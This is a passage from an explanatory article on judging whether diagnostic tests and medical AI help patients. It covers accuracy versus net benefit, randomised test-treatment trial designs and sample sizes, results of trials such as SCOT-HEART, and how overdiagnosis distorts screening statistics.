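So a ten-point rise in sensitivity prevents less than one event among 10,000 people. Compared with the old test, the new one gives the right answer to 50 more sick people but the wrong answer to 190 more healthy people, so its agreement with the labels is 1.4 points lower, even if the labels are perfect. An evaluator who chose between the tests by overall agreement would pick the old one, which leads to slightly worse outcomes.

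The result depends on how risky a false alarm is and how common the disease is. If a false alarm carried a 1.4% risk of causing an event instead of 1%, the new test would do more harm than good. It would also do more harm than good if only 1% of people were sick, because finding 10 extra cases would avert 0.5 events, while 198 extra false alarms would cause about 2. The same AI, with the same sensitivity and specificity, could therefore benefit patients in a specialist clinic and harm people in a screening programme.

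Partial uptake makes the gain smaller still. If doctors believe 80% of the new positive results and offer treatment to 90% of those patients, and 80% of the patients offered treatment accept, then about 58% of patients with a new positive result are treated. The net gain falls from 0.6 events to about 0.35.

The formula assumes that people who don't receive the treatment also escape the harms of a false alarm, which isn't always true. If the harm comes from a biopsy that everyone with a positive result has, but only 70% of the additional sick people the test finds then accept treatment, the test averts 1.75 events and still causes 1.9. The formula also leaves out speed, reassurance and other benefits that don't come from accuracy, so a team would have to estimate those separately.

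To estimate uptake, researchers can study whether a test changes what doctors do. The most common method is to ask doctors for their plans before and after they see the result. Staub and colleagues warn that doctors may be less careful about the first plan because they know they can revise it. Randomising patients to different tests and recording their actual treatment avoids this problem. But neither method shows whether the new treatment was better for the patient.

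### When accuracy is enough

Researchers don't always need to follow patients to find out whether a new test will help them. *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test* (Lord, Irwig and Simes, 2006) explains when accuracy studies are enough. If the new test finds the same kind of cases as the old one, and trials have already shown that treatment works for those cases, researchers can combine accuracy results with those trial results. This applies most clearly when the new test is just as sensitive as the old one but is safer or raises fewer false alarms.

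If the new test is more sensitive, it will find cases that the old test missed. Earlier treatment trials may have included only patients whose disease the old test could detect, so their results may not apply to the extra cases. Lord, Irwig and Simes therefore recommend waiting for trials that treat the extra cases, unless there is good reason to think that these patients have the same kind of disease or that treatment works equally well across the whole range of cases.

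Two tests with equal sensitivity may not find the same people. If each detects 80 of 100 cases, they might have only 60 in common. Researchers need to compare the tests on the same patients to find out. The argument also depends on doctors acting on the new test as they did on the old one, which the surgeons in the PET trial did not do.

A new test that finds fewer cases but raises fewer false alarms is better for patients only if the benefit of avoiding needless treatment outweighs the harm of missing some people who need it. Staub and colleagues give the example of a rapid blood-clotting test that doctors can use during surgery to avoid unnecessary plasma transfusions. A falsely reassuring result should do little damage, because doctors would still treat a patient who was visibly bleeding, but the researchers who proposed the test wanted a trial to check this.

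### Why the extra cases may respond differently

*Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, by Staub, Lord and colleagues, describes two assumptions that researchers make when they apply the results of old treatment trials to the extra cases. They assume that treatment reduces risk by the same proportion in the extra cases as in the old ones, and that the extra patients' risk without treatment is high enough for that reduction to outweigh the harms of treatment.

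The second assumption can fail even when the first one holds. In the example of 10,000 people, suppose the cases found by the old test had a 20% risk of an event without treatment. A treatment that cut this risk by a quarter would lower it to 15%, which is the five-point benefit in the table. Now suppose the 50 extra cases are milder and have only an 8% risk. The same treatment would lower it to 6%, a two-point benefit. Treating the extra cases would then avert one event while the false alarms would still cause 1.9, so the new test would do more harm than good even though the treatment cuts risk by the same proportion in both groups.

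Correctly diagnosing a blood clot in the lungs may not help the patient. CT scans detect milder cases than the older method, which compares air flow and blood flow in the lungs. The drugs that treat clots can cause serious bleeding, and a patient with a small clot may benefit less from them. If the clot would never have harmed the patient, treatment can only do harm.

Extra cases might also benefit *more* than the old ones, for instance if a new test finds tumours while surgery can still cure them. Staub and colleagues caution that when a test detects disease earlier than doctors could before, there may be too little evidence to judge the benefit of treatment. Their example is MRI for women with breast cancer, which reveals further areas of cancer that other scans miss and often leads to more extensive surgery. The extra surgery may help stop the cancer returning in the breast, but a false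 alarm can lead to an unnecessary mastectomy. They argue that the case for this surgery would be stronger if researchers showed that cancer was more likely to return in women with positive MRI scans, and that extensive surgery reduced this risk by a similar proportion in women with more and less widespread disease. Where doubt remains, they recommend randomising such patients to different treatments.

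*Using the principles of randomized controlled trial design to guide test evaluation* (2009) describes a practical way to find the missing evidence. Researchers draw a diagram of the trial they would ideally run, from the test to the patient's outcome, and mark each step where the new test might make a difference. They then check whether existing studies answer the question at each of those steps. If so, they may not need to run the trial.

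For an AI that finds the same cancers as radiologists with fewer false alarms, most of the evidence may already exist. Researchers would mainly need to check its accuracy and whether radiologists trust it enough to call back fewer women. For an AI that finds cancers radiologists miss, the diagram would have a gap at treatment, because past trials may have included few women with cancers like these. Randomising such women to treatment or no treatment would be difficult, since few women or doctors would agree to leave a known cancer untreated. Researchers can instead randomise women to have their mammograms read with or without the AI, before anyone knows who has cancer.

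## How randomised test–treatment trials are designed

The simplest test–treatment trial has two arms, as when researchers randomise women to have their mammograms read with or without the AI. In other designs, researchers randomise only some of the participants, or they randomise who sees a result, which treatment people receive, or which clinics use the test. The design determines which links between test and outcome researchers can study and how many people they need.

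### Randomising people to test A or test B

In a two-arm trial, researchers assign each person at random to test A or test B. Doctors use the result to choose a treatment, and researchers follow everyone in both arms and compare their outcomes. This isolates the effect of choosing one test over the other, including everything that follows from the choice. One arm may have no test. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which some patients with indigestion were tested for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and those who tested positive took drugs to eradicate it. Patients who tested negative took acid-suppressing drugs, as did everyone in the untested arm.

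Researchers running such a trial don't have to decide which test was right, so they can find that a new test is better than the reference standard. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, illustrate this with an imaginary scanner for blood clots in the leg. It doesn't detect harmless clots, but it finds small, dangerous ones that the reference standard, an X-ray method called venography, might miss. An accuracy study would count each missed harmless clot as an error, whereas a trial could show that patients who had the scanner did better than those who had venography. A trial could likewise show that patients benefit from an AI that finds cancers radiologists miss.

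A two-arm trial also captures effects of testing that don't depend on the test result. For example, *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) cites a trial of a test for blocked fallopian tubes, in which infertile women benefited when the test used an oil-based fluid instead of a water-based one. Two-arm trials also count patients whose test failed or gave no clear answer.

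If the two arms have similar outcomes, the comparison alone can't show which step between the test and the outcome failed, or whether the trial was too small.

### Why the difference between the arms shrinks

Two-arm trials need to be large because most participants would get the same treatment whichever test they had. Suppose that two tests disagree in 10% of patients, and that following the better test in those cases cuts the risk of a stroke or other serious event from 30% to 20%. Among 1,000 patients, we might see:

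| | Events if doctors follow the old test | Events if doctors follow the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients on whom the tests disagree | 30 | 20 |
| 900 patients on whom the tests agree | 70 | 70 |
| All 1,000 patients | 100 (10%) | 90 (9%) |

The new test prevents a third of the events among the patients it affects, but the overall rates differ by only one percentage point. This effect is called dilution. In general:

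overall difference = share of patients on whom the tests disagree × difference in outcome among those patients

### Randomising only the discordant cases

Rodger and colleagues credit a more efficient design to Bossuyt, Lijmer and Mol's *Randomised comparisons of medical tests* (2000). Researchers give every patient both tests. If the results agree, the patient gets the treatment they indicate. If the results disagree, researchers randomise the patient to be treated according to test A or test B, and they compare outcomes only among these patients.

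This design isolates the question of which test to follow when the two disagree. If the AI flags a mammogram that the radiologist has cleared, researchers would randomise the woman either to further tests, following the AI, or to routine screening, following the radiologist. Hot and colleagues point out that researchers can also analyse the two kinds of disagreement separately. The results might show that doctors should follow the AI when it clears a woman the radiologist flagged, but not when it flags a woman the radiologist cleared.

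To see how much smaller such a trial can be, we can use a standard formula given by Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*:

people per arm = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the event rates in the two arms, and *p̄* is their average. The number 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The number 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For our example, the formula gives:

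| | Randomise everyone | Randomise only the discordant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Event rates to compare | 10% and 9% | 30% and 20% |
| People per arm | About 13,500 | 294 |
| People who need testing | About 27,000 | 5,880 |
| Tests performed | About 27,000 | 11,760 |

If nothing else changed, a difference one-tenth as large would require 100 times as many people. The actual ratio per arm is about 46, because events are rarer across the whole group, so their number varies less by chance. The discordant design still has to test 5,880 people to find 588 on whom the tests disagree, so the overall saving is about 4.6-fold. In *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011) found the design nearly four times as efficient as a conventional trial in a published example.

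These calculations depend on guesses about people researchers have rarely studied. Switching to a new test can correct false alarms, create new ones, find cases the old test missed, or miss cases it found. Hot and colleagues note that accuracy studies can show how often each change happens, but researchers usually have to ask clinicians how much each one would affect outcomes.

Elzner and colleagues gave an example based on FOAM, a trial that compared two tests for blocked fallopian tubes, a foam ultrasound and an X-ray. They assumed that the tests would disagree in 8.4% of women, and that 58% of these women would have a baby if doctors followed the ultrasound, compared with 48% if they followed the X-ray. A trial to detect this difference would need 9,286 women, including 780 whose tests disagreed.

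The 8.4% figure was the lowest possible rate of disagreement given the two tests' accuracy, and it implies that the ultrasound is right whenever they disagree. If each test is right in some of those cases, the gains and losses partly cancel out. In simulations with more disagreement, Elzner and colleagues needed about three times as many discordant cases on average. They suggest checking the overall success rate partway through the trial, without comparing the arms, and adjusting its size if the original guess was wrong.

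### What the smaller trial gives up

The discordant design requires every participant to have both tests. This may be unethical if one test carries a serious risk, and the design won't work if having one test changes the result of the other. It is easier to use with an AI that reads images on its own, because the AI and the radiologist can read the same mammogram. If the AI instead advises the radiologist, researchers need two separate readings of each mammogram, one with the AI's advice and one without.

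The comparison also misses any effect a test has other than through its result. Everyone has the side effects of both tests, and if doctors wait for both results before treating anyone, a faster test loses its advantage. An AI whose main benefit was giving women same-day results could show no benefit in this kind of trial.

Rodger and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that discordant patients may differ from other patients, so the results may not generalise. This matters less for choosing between the tests, since discordant patients are the people whose treatment depends on the choice. The second, more serious objection is that doctors would know the tests had disagreed, which might change how they treated the patient or whether they and the patient agreed to take part. Hooper and colleagues recommend randomising people before the tests, so that nobody can use the results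 to decide who enters the trial. With the right analysis, this gives the same precision as randomising afterwards.

### Randomising whether doctors see the result

Researchers can avoid telling doctors about disagreements by giving every patient both tests and revealing only one result, chosen at random. Doctors treat each patient according to the result they see. Researchers can then compare the whole arms, or open the hidden results and compare only the discordant cases. In our example, a trial of 5,880 people would have about 294 discordant cases in each arm, as many as the discordant design needs. Rodger and colleagues add that researchers can use the hidden results to calculate accuracy.

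The design also works with a single test. Hot and colleagues describe a trial of 150 pregnant women whose babies seemed to be growing too slowly. All had an ultrasound scan of blood flow in the umbilical cord. In one group, doctors saw the results, and the researchers strongly urged them not to admit women to hospital for slow growth if blood flow was normal. In the other group, the results stayed hidden and the women had standard care. Since everyone had the scan, comparing the groups isolates the effect of knowing the result.

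This design suits AI well because software can read every mammogram while radiologists see its output for only half of them. Researchers could compare women whose AI warnings were shown to the radiologist with women whose warnings were hidden. Some hidden warnings will be correct, so researchers need to decide beforehand when a warning is serious enough to reveal.

### Randomising treatment within each result group

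In another design, researchers test everyone, then separately randomise people with positive results and people with negative results to treatment or no treatment. Hot and colleagues call this a treatment-by-marker interaction design. It shows whether the test result predicts who will benefit from treatment.

Suppose treatment cuts the risk of an event from 20% to 10% in people who test positive and leaves it at 8% in people who test negative. Doctors should then use the test to decide whom to treat. But if treatment lowers the risk by five percentage points in both groups, doctors may as well treat everyone, even if the test is good at predicting who is at higher risk.

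Because researchers assign the treatment, this design can't show whether doctors would act on the result in practice. It is also acceptable only when there is real doubt about whether to treat, as there might be for a mild abnormality that only an AI can detect.

### How well researchers have run these trials

Two reviews examined the same 103 test–treatment trials, published between 2004 and 2007. Ninety compared parallel groups, and nine randomised whether to reveal a result. In their review of bias, Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues judged 101 of the trials to be at risk. That figure partly reflects poor reporting, since 60% of the reports didn't give enough information to judge whether staff could have predicted which arm the next patient would join.

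Only 5% of the trials blinded patients to which test was guiding their care, and only 4% blinded the people treating them. Outcome assessors were blinded in 21%. Blinding matters most for outcomes such as pain, where a patient's or assessor's expectations can affect the result.

Hiding the test from doctors can create a different problem by taking away a decision they would normally make. In one trial of patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs, investigators who were not treating the patients decided who needed a lung scan. The others had a fake scan, and their doctors received a fake normal report, which hid who had really been scanned. Hiding the test from the people who assess outcomes, instead of from doctors, avoids this problem.

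Missing data were also common. In 57% of the trials, researchers excluded people after randomisation or lacked some people's outcomes, and about a quarter of all the trials lost more than 10% of their participants this way. In one trial, infertile women had keyhole surgery to look for a cause either before fertility treatment or only if a first treatment failed. The researchers compared how often women changed treatment, but counted only those who had the surgery. Changes then appeared more common in the delayed group (13 of 23 women) than in the other (31 of 64). Among all the women randomised, they were less common in the delayed group (13 of 77, against 31 of 77). The original analysis left out women in the delayed group who became pregnant before they needed surgery. Researchers testing an AI would make a similar mistake if they compared only the women called back in each arm.

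Another trial compared early MRI with standard tests, usually X-rays, for suspected wrist fractures. It measured how long patients wore a plaster cast unnecessarily, but the researchers judged what was unnecessary by MRI in one arm and by the standard tests in the other. They needed an unbiased standard that they could use in both arms.

Most of the trials were probably also too small. The median was 166 people per arm, compared with 425 in a sample of other trials from the same period, even though dilution means trials of tests usually need to be larger. In an example from Hot and colleagues, 126 patients who had trouble swallowing were given one of two swallowing tests, and pneumonia developed in 18% of one group and 12% of the other. A trial would need 986 patients to detect a difference of that size reliably.

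The other review, Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues (2017), in *Research waste in diagnostic trials*, checked whether the reports described the test, how doctors used it to make a diagnosis, how they chose a treatment, and the treatment itself. Even a brief description counted:

| | Described for the new strategy | Described for the comparison strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The test | 64% | 39% |
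| How doctors made the diagnosis | 49% | 34% |
| How doctors chose the treatment | 45% | 33% |
| The treatment | 21% | 16% |

Only five of the 103 trials described all four for both strategies. Without this information, other doctors can't copy a successful strategy, and nobody can tell why an unsuccessful one failed.

Rodger and colleagues want researchers to evaluate tests as rigorously as drugs, with randomised trials. The review of bias more cautiously recommends first checking that a trial can be large enough, measure outcomes the same way in both arms and hide the test from the people who assess outcomes. Where bias is unavoidable, it suggests that smaller observational studies and models may be more valid. The trials it reviewed are old and reporting has improved since, but better reporting doesn't make a trial large enough.

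### What AI adds

A doctor who uses an AI with some patients may apply what they learn from it to patients in the comparison group, which is called contamination. *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism*, the protocol for a trial of software that predicts blood clots in hospital patients, acknowledges this possibility. Contamination can greatly increase the number of people a trial needs. In our two-arm example, if the comparison arm got half the benefit of the new test, the rates would be 9.5% and 9%, and the trial would need about 53,000 people per arm instead of 13,500.

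Researchers can reduce contamination by randomising clinicians or whole clinics, an approach called cluster randomisation. Each clinician or clinic works with or without the AI, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. This isolates the effect of giving clinicians the tool, including anything they learn from it. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* randomised 19 general practices because every clinician in a practice could see the software once it was installed. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinicians in a Kenyan trial of a language model, although a configuration error briefly gave some in the comparison group access to the AI.

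Cluster trials need more patients because people treated by the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by:

1 + (patients per cluster − 1) × correlation between patients in the same cluster

With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, this doubles the number of patients.

Researchers with few hospitals can switch the AI on and off in each one. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, a protocol for a trial of software that detects fractures, divides the hospitals into three clusters. Each cluster alternates between a month with the AI and a month without it for six months, and researchers randomise which comes first. This lets them compare each hospital with itself, but *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, warns that what clinicians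 learn while using the AI may carry over to periods without it. That would make the AI look less useful than it is. If clinicians instead came to rely on the AI and did worse without it, the trial would exaggerate its benefit.

The software may also change before the trial ends. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional trials are poorly suited to AI because a model may be out of date by the time the results appear. They also worry about changes in medical practice, such as the new 2016 definition of sepsis, which they say would cause "catastrophic confounding" in a trial under way at the time. That seems too strong for a trial that recruits to both arms throughout, since the change would affect both arms. The new definition would also do little damage to a trial whose outcome was death, which doesn't depend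 on how doctors define sepsis.

The risk that the software will be out of date is harder to avoid. One solution is to test a fixed version. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* proposes a trial across several regions in which every site uses the same recorded version, the same threshold for flagging a mammogram, and the same rule for settling disagreements between the AI and the radiologist. Researchers would then know exactly what they had tested, though hospitals might be using a newer version by the time the results were reported.

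The alternative is to allow updates during the trial. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* describes trials in which developers retrain the software partway through, but warns that unvalidated updates may put patients at risk. Such a trial can still fairly compare using a regularly updated AI with not using one. But its result is an average over several versions, so a harmful update could go unnoticed if the other versions did well.

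## What randomised trials of diagnostic tests have found

Most randomised trials of diagnostic tests have found no clear difference in patient outcomes. Researchers disagree about whether this is because better tests rarely help patients or because the trials were too small to detect the benefit.

### How often patients did better

El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies*, took a random sample of 7,500 records from a search of the medical literature up to 2013. They found 103 trials that compared ways of diagnosing people with symptoms and reported at least one patient-important outcome. They left out trials of screening. For each type of outcome, they recorded the most important result in each trial:

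| Outcome | Trials reporting it | Trials with a significant difference | Other trials large enough to detect a 25% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 41 | 1 | 2 of 40 |
| Illness and complications (morbidity) | 63 | 11 | 10 of 52 |
| Symptoms, quality of life or function | 14 | 1 | 3 of 13 |
| A combination of outcomes | 10 | 1 | 0 of 9 |

Two trials each appear in two rows, so 12 of the 103 trials had a significant result. If no test had any effect on survival, we would still expect about two of the 41 trials to show a significant difference by chance. One positive trial is therefore not good evidence that better tests save lives. For morbidity, we would expect about three significant results by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all 11.

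However, only four of the 11 trials counted medical problems that better information might have prevented, such as internal bleeding. Five counted procedures that patients avoided, such as emergency caesareans. In one of these five, the procedure was the surgical test that the new test was meant to replace, so everyone in the comparison group had it. Of the other two trials, one counted discharges from hospital and one counted side effects of the test. The positive trial in the last row used ultrasound to help a drug dissolve blood clots in stroke patients, which is closer to a treatment than a test.

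An earlier survey, *Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes* (Siontis et al., 2014), had similar results. It examined 140 trials containing 153 comparisons between tests. Patients' outcomes improved significantly in 28 comparisons, or 18%.

### Finding more without helping more

A trial of scans for blood clots in the lungs shows how a test can find more disease with little visible benefit. According to NEJM Clinician, CT angiography has largely replaced lung scintigraphy, the older scan of air flow and blood flow. The trial, published by Anderson and colleagues in 2007, randomised 1,417 people with a suspected clot at five hospitals to one scan or the other.

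Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018) describes the trial. Doctors received a standard report that gave the result but not which scan the patient had. Patients without a clear answer then had a leg ultrasound. Doctors diagnosed a clot in the lungs or legs in 19.2% of patients in the CT group, compared with 14.2% in the scintigraphy group. In an accuracy study that used CT as the reference standard, scintigraphy would have appeared to miss about a quarter of the cases.

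If the missed clots were dangerous, patients cleared by scintigraphy should have had many more clots later than those cleared by CT. Over the next three months, 6 of the 611 people cleared in the scintigraphy group had a clot, compared with 2 of the 561 cleared in the CT group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

CT would have diagnosed clots in about another 36 of the 716 people in the scintigraphy group (5 per cent). The rate of later clots was about 0.6 percentage points higher in that group, a difference of roughly four people. This suggests that about one in nine of the undiagnosed clots led to another within three months, but the numbers are so small that the true share could be zero or much higher.

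Washington University Emergency Medicine concludes that some clots found by CT may be harmless, but notes that doctors don't know which ones. Doctors therefore can't tell which patients should go without treatment to avoid its risk of bleeding. An AI that found small clots radiologists had missed would raise the same problem.

The trial does not prove that the extra clots were harmless. It was designed to test whether CT was substantially worse than scintigraphy, and three months is too short to detect some lasting damage to the lungs. The comparison of later clots also leaves out everyone who had already been diagnosed, so it can't show whether treating the extra cases helped or harmed those patients. Among the people cleared, 3.0% died in the CT group and 4.9% in the scintigraphy group. The difference may be due to chance, or CT may have removed more of the sick people from the comparison.

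Rodger and colleagues describe a similar result for clots in the leg. One group of patients had repeated ultrasound scans, and the other had an ultrasound and a blood test, followed by an X-ray of the veins if the blood test was positive and the ultrasound was not. The second strategy found 4% more clots, but patients did no better. Rodger and colleagues think the extra clots were probably small ones in the calf that did not need treatment.

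Imaging for low back pain can fail for a different reason. MRI gives doctors and patients detailed knowledge of the spine (Jensen, Claus and Leboeuf-Yde, 2010, *Routine versus needs-based MRI in patients with prolonged low back pain*), but experts normally discourage routine imaging for back pain. In a trial by Jarvik and colleagues (2003), patients had either a rapid MRI or an X-ray. A year later, the two groups had similar levels of disability, although patients and doctors preferred the MRI. An accuracy study would have favoured MRI, since MRI shows discs and nerves that X-rays don't. But people without pain often have worn discs too, so finding one doesn't establish what is causing a patient's pain or how to relieve it.

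### Scans that changed what happened

A scan is more likely to help when doctors can act on what it finds. In one of the trials that El Dib and colleagues surveyed, some patients with suspected lung cancer had a PET scan as well as the usual tests before surgeons decided whether to operate. Of the 92 patients who had the scan, 19 had a chest operation that proved futile, compared with 39 of the 96 who had only the usual tests. An accuracy study could have shown that PET detects cancer that has spread, but not whether surgeons would cancel operations because of it. Surgeons in the PET trial described earlier did not cancel operations because of the scan.

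SCOT-HEART, a Scottish trial, is a stronger example because it followed 4,146 people for about ten years. All had chest pain that might have come from heart disease. Half had standard care, and half also had a CT scan of the arteries that supply the heart. Williams, Wereski and colleagues (2025), in *Coronary CT angiography-guided management of patients with stable chest pain*, report the ten-year results:

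| | Standard care plus CT (2,073 people) | Standard care (2,073 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fatal heart attack or death from coronary heart disease | 137 (6.6%) | 171 (8.2%) |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 90 (4.3%) | 124 (6.0%) |
| Death from any cause | 168 (8.1%) | 166 (8.0%) |
| Procedure to restore blood flow to the heart | 315 (15.2%) | 318 (15.3%) |

The main outcome, shown in the first row, amounts to one fewer event for about every 60 people offered a scan. The difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.044), and the benefit was in heart attacks, not deaths.

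Williams and colleagues describe the benefit as sustained, which is right if they mean that the early gain did not disappear. After five years there had been 48 events in the CT group and 81 in the other group, a difference of 33. After ten years the difference was 34. The outcome definitions changed slightly between the two analyses, but almost all of the benefit seems to have come in the first five years.

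The scan probably helped by showing doctors who needed preventive drugs. Adamson, Williams and colleagues (2019) report in *Guiding Therapy by Coronary CT Angiography Improves Outcomes* that doctors changed treatment within six weeks for 23% of the CT group and 5% of the other group. Many of the changes were for people whose arteries were diseased but not severely narrowed. Of these people, 160 started taking a statin, which lowers cholesterol, as did 56 people with severe narrowing and 2 with normal arteries.

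An accuracy study would have shown that CT detects diseased arteries well, but it could have missed this benefit. If its reference standard was narrowing severe enough to cause chest pain, it would have classed the people with milder disease, 38% of those scanned, as healthy. It might also have left out some patients. *How should CT coronary angiography be integrated into the management of patients* reports that SCOT-HEART included people with irregular heart rhythms and other conditions that had excluded them from accuracy studies.

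The size of the early benefit is harder to explain. At five years, the main outcome was 41% less common in the CT group. After one year, 59% of that group were taking a statin, compared with 50% of the other group, and use of drugs that prevent clots was 11 percentage points higher. Even if the drugs halved a person's risk, a 41% reduction would require about four-fifths of all the expected events to occur among the extra people treated.

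Adamson and colleagues tested whether the extra drugs could explain the result, using a model that assumed the drugs went to the patients at highest risk. In the model, the CT group would have had about 84 events without the extra treatment, instead of 48. But they call this a best-case scenario, so the model shows only that the explanation is possible. The ten-year reduction of 21% is easier to believe.

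PROMISE, a larger trial of 10,003 patients, found no such benefit. It compared CT with tests of how well the heart works, such as an electrocardiogram during exercise. Williams and colleagues report that after two years, 3.3% of the CT group and 3.0% of the other group had died or had a heart attack, a hospital stay for worsening chest pain, or a major complication of a procedure.

This contradicts SCOT-HEART less directly than it seems to. PROMISE replaced other tests with CT, whereas SCOT-HEART added CT to standard care. PROMISE also had a shorter follow-up, and *Coronary atherosclerosis imaging by CT to improve clinical outcomes* notes that SCOT-HEART's own result was not quite significant after two years either. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that CT would help as much everywhere. Fleischmann (2025) reports an editorialist's view that standard care today probably differs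 from the care in SCOT-HEART, where most patients first had an exercise test.

### Why so few trials show a benefit

Siontis and colleagues argue that neither a test's accuracy nor its effect on doctors' decisions reliably indicates whether patients will benefit. They looked for correlations between effects in the same trial, where 1 would mean that larger effects on decisions always went with larger effects on patients and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.18 for the use of treatment, 0.05 for the use of further tests, and −0.24 for accuracy.

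The correlation with accuracy is weak evidence. Its P value was 0.51, which implies that only about ten comparisons had data on both accuracy and outcomes. An analysis of so few comparisons could easily miss even a true correlation of 0.6.

*Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing* (Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks, 2015) also objects to measuring decisions by counting treatments and further tests. A more accurate test might lead doctors to treat different people without treating more of them. It might also increase further testing by finding people who need it, or reduce it by making doctors more confident.

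Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks's other main objection is that tests can help patients by routes other than accuracy, such as speed. In one trial they cite, emergency doctors used a portable ultrasound scanner on injured patients. Patients who needed surgery reached it in 57 minutes on average, instead of 166, and fewer patients had serious complications. Doctors also ordered fewer CT scans, but Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks argue that this did not contribute to the better outcomes. Comparing CT use with complications would therefore miss the reason patients did better.

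This is a good explanation for the weak correlations, but it doesn't explain why so few trials found a benefit. A test that can help by several routes should be more likely to help.

The small size of the trials is a better explanation. The median trial in El Dib and colleagues' survey had 248 patients. By the standard formula for a two-arm trial, that is enough to reliably detect a fall in the rate of an event from 20% to about 8%, but detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 1,800 patients. If SCOT-HEART had enrolled only 248 people, there would have been about 8 events in one group and 10 in the other after ten years, too few to draw a conclusion.

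Even the trials that El Dib and colleagues counted as large enough could have missed worthwhile benefits. To count, a trial had to be able to detect a 25% reduction in events across all patients. But if a new test changes treatment for only a tenth of patients, and those patients are at average risk, preventing every event among them would cut the total by only 10%. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks also cite this kind of dilution as a reason so few trials find significant effects.

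Small trials can also exaggerate benefits, because only a large difference in a small trial will be statistically significant. Among the ten trials in the survey that found significantly fewer complications or procedures, the smallest reduction was about a third. Larger trials of the same tests would probably find smaller effects.

The trials were small, so their low success rate doesn't show whether accurate tests rarely or usually help. A trial too small to detect a benefit may also be too small to detect harm. The trials of clots and back pain are more informative because they suggest specific reasons for the lack of benefit. Some of the extra disease detected may not need treatment, and some findings don't help doctors decide what to do.

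El Dib and colleagues want larger and better trials. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks are more cautious because such trials are often too expensive and slow. They recommend models that combine evidence about each step from the test to the patient's health. SCOT-HEART supports running trials, since few people would have predicted a benefit as large as the one it found at five years. But its researchers could use Scotland's national health records to follow 96% of their patients for ten years, which most teams testing a new scan or an AI will not be able to do.

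## Screening that found more disease without better outcomes

Unlike tests for people with chest pain or a suspected blood clot, screening looks for disease in people without symptoms. Some of the disease it finds is real but would never have harmed the person. Detecting such disease is called *overdiagnosis*. For cancer, *Estimation of overdiagnosis using short-term trends and lead time estimates* defines it as diagnosing, through screening, a cancer that doctors would not otherwise have diagnosed in the person's lifetime.

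An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Suppose the AI flags a tiny tumour in a 55-year-old woman's breast, and the tumour is growing so slowly that she would have died of something else at 85 without knowing about it. A biopsy confirms the cancer, so the AI's answer matches an accurate label, but the woman has surgery she did not need.

A better reference standard can't solve this problem, because a biopsy shows what the cells are now, while the harm depends on what they would have done over the next 30 years. Following the woman after treatment doesn't help either, because if she is well ten years after surgery, she looks like a success whether or not she needed the operation.

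### How survival figures mislead

Overdiagnosis can also make a useless screening programme look as if it saves lives. Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, give an example in which screening finds 2,000 harmless cancers and has no effect on the 1,000 dangerous ones:

| | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cancers diagnosed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
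| Harmless cancers diagnosed | 0 | 2,000 |
| Patients dead within five years | 600 | 600 |
| Patients alive after five years | 400 | 2,400 |
| Five-year survival | 40% | 80% |

The survival rate doubles even though the same 600 people die. Agreement with the reference label is just as misleading. If biopsy is the reference standard, a test that finds all 3,000 cancers has a sensitivity of 100%, while one that finds only the 1,000 dangerous cancers has a sensitivity of 33%, even though it would spare 2,000 people needless treatment.

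Survival rates can also rise without any overdiagnosis, because screening brings diagnosis forward by a period called the *lead time*. Wegwarth and colleagues imagine a group of patients who are diagnosed when symptoms appear at 67 and die at 70, so their five-year survival rate is 0%. If screening finds their cancers at 60, a lead time of seven years, and they still die at 70, the rate is 100% even though none of them lives any longer.

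Cancer mortality avoids both problems because it divides deaths by the whole population, including people without a diagnosis. In the example, 600 people die with or without screening, so mortality stays the same.

Many doctors mistake higher survival rates or more detected cancers for evidence that screening saves lives. Wegwarth and colleagues described two imaginary screening tests to 412 US primary care doctors. One test raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and 69% of the doctors said they would definitely recommend it. The other cut cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people, and only 23% said the same. Both sets of figures came from real data on prostate cancer. The study also found that 47% of the doctors believed that finding more cancers in screened people proves that screening saves lives.

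### Tumours that did not need finding

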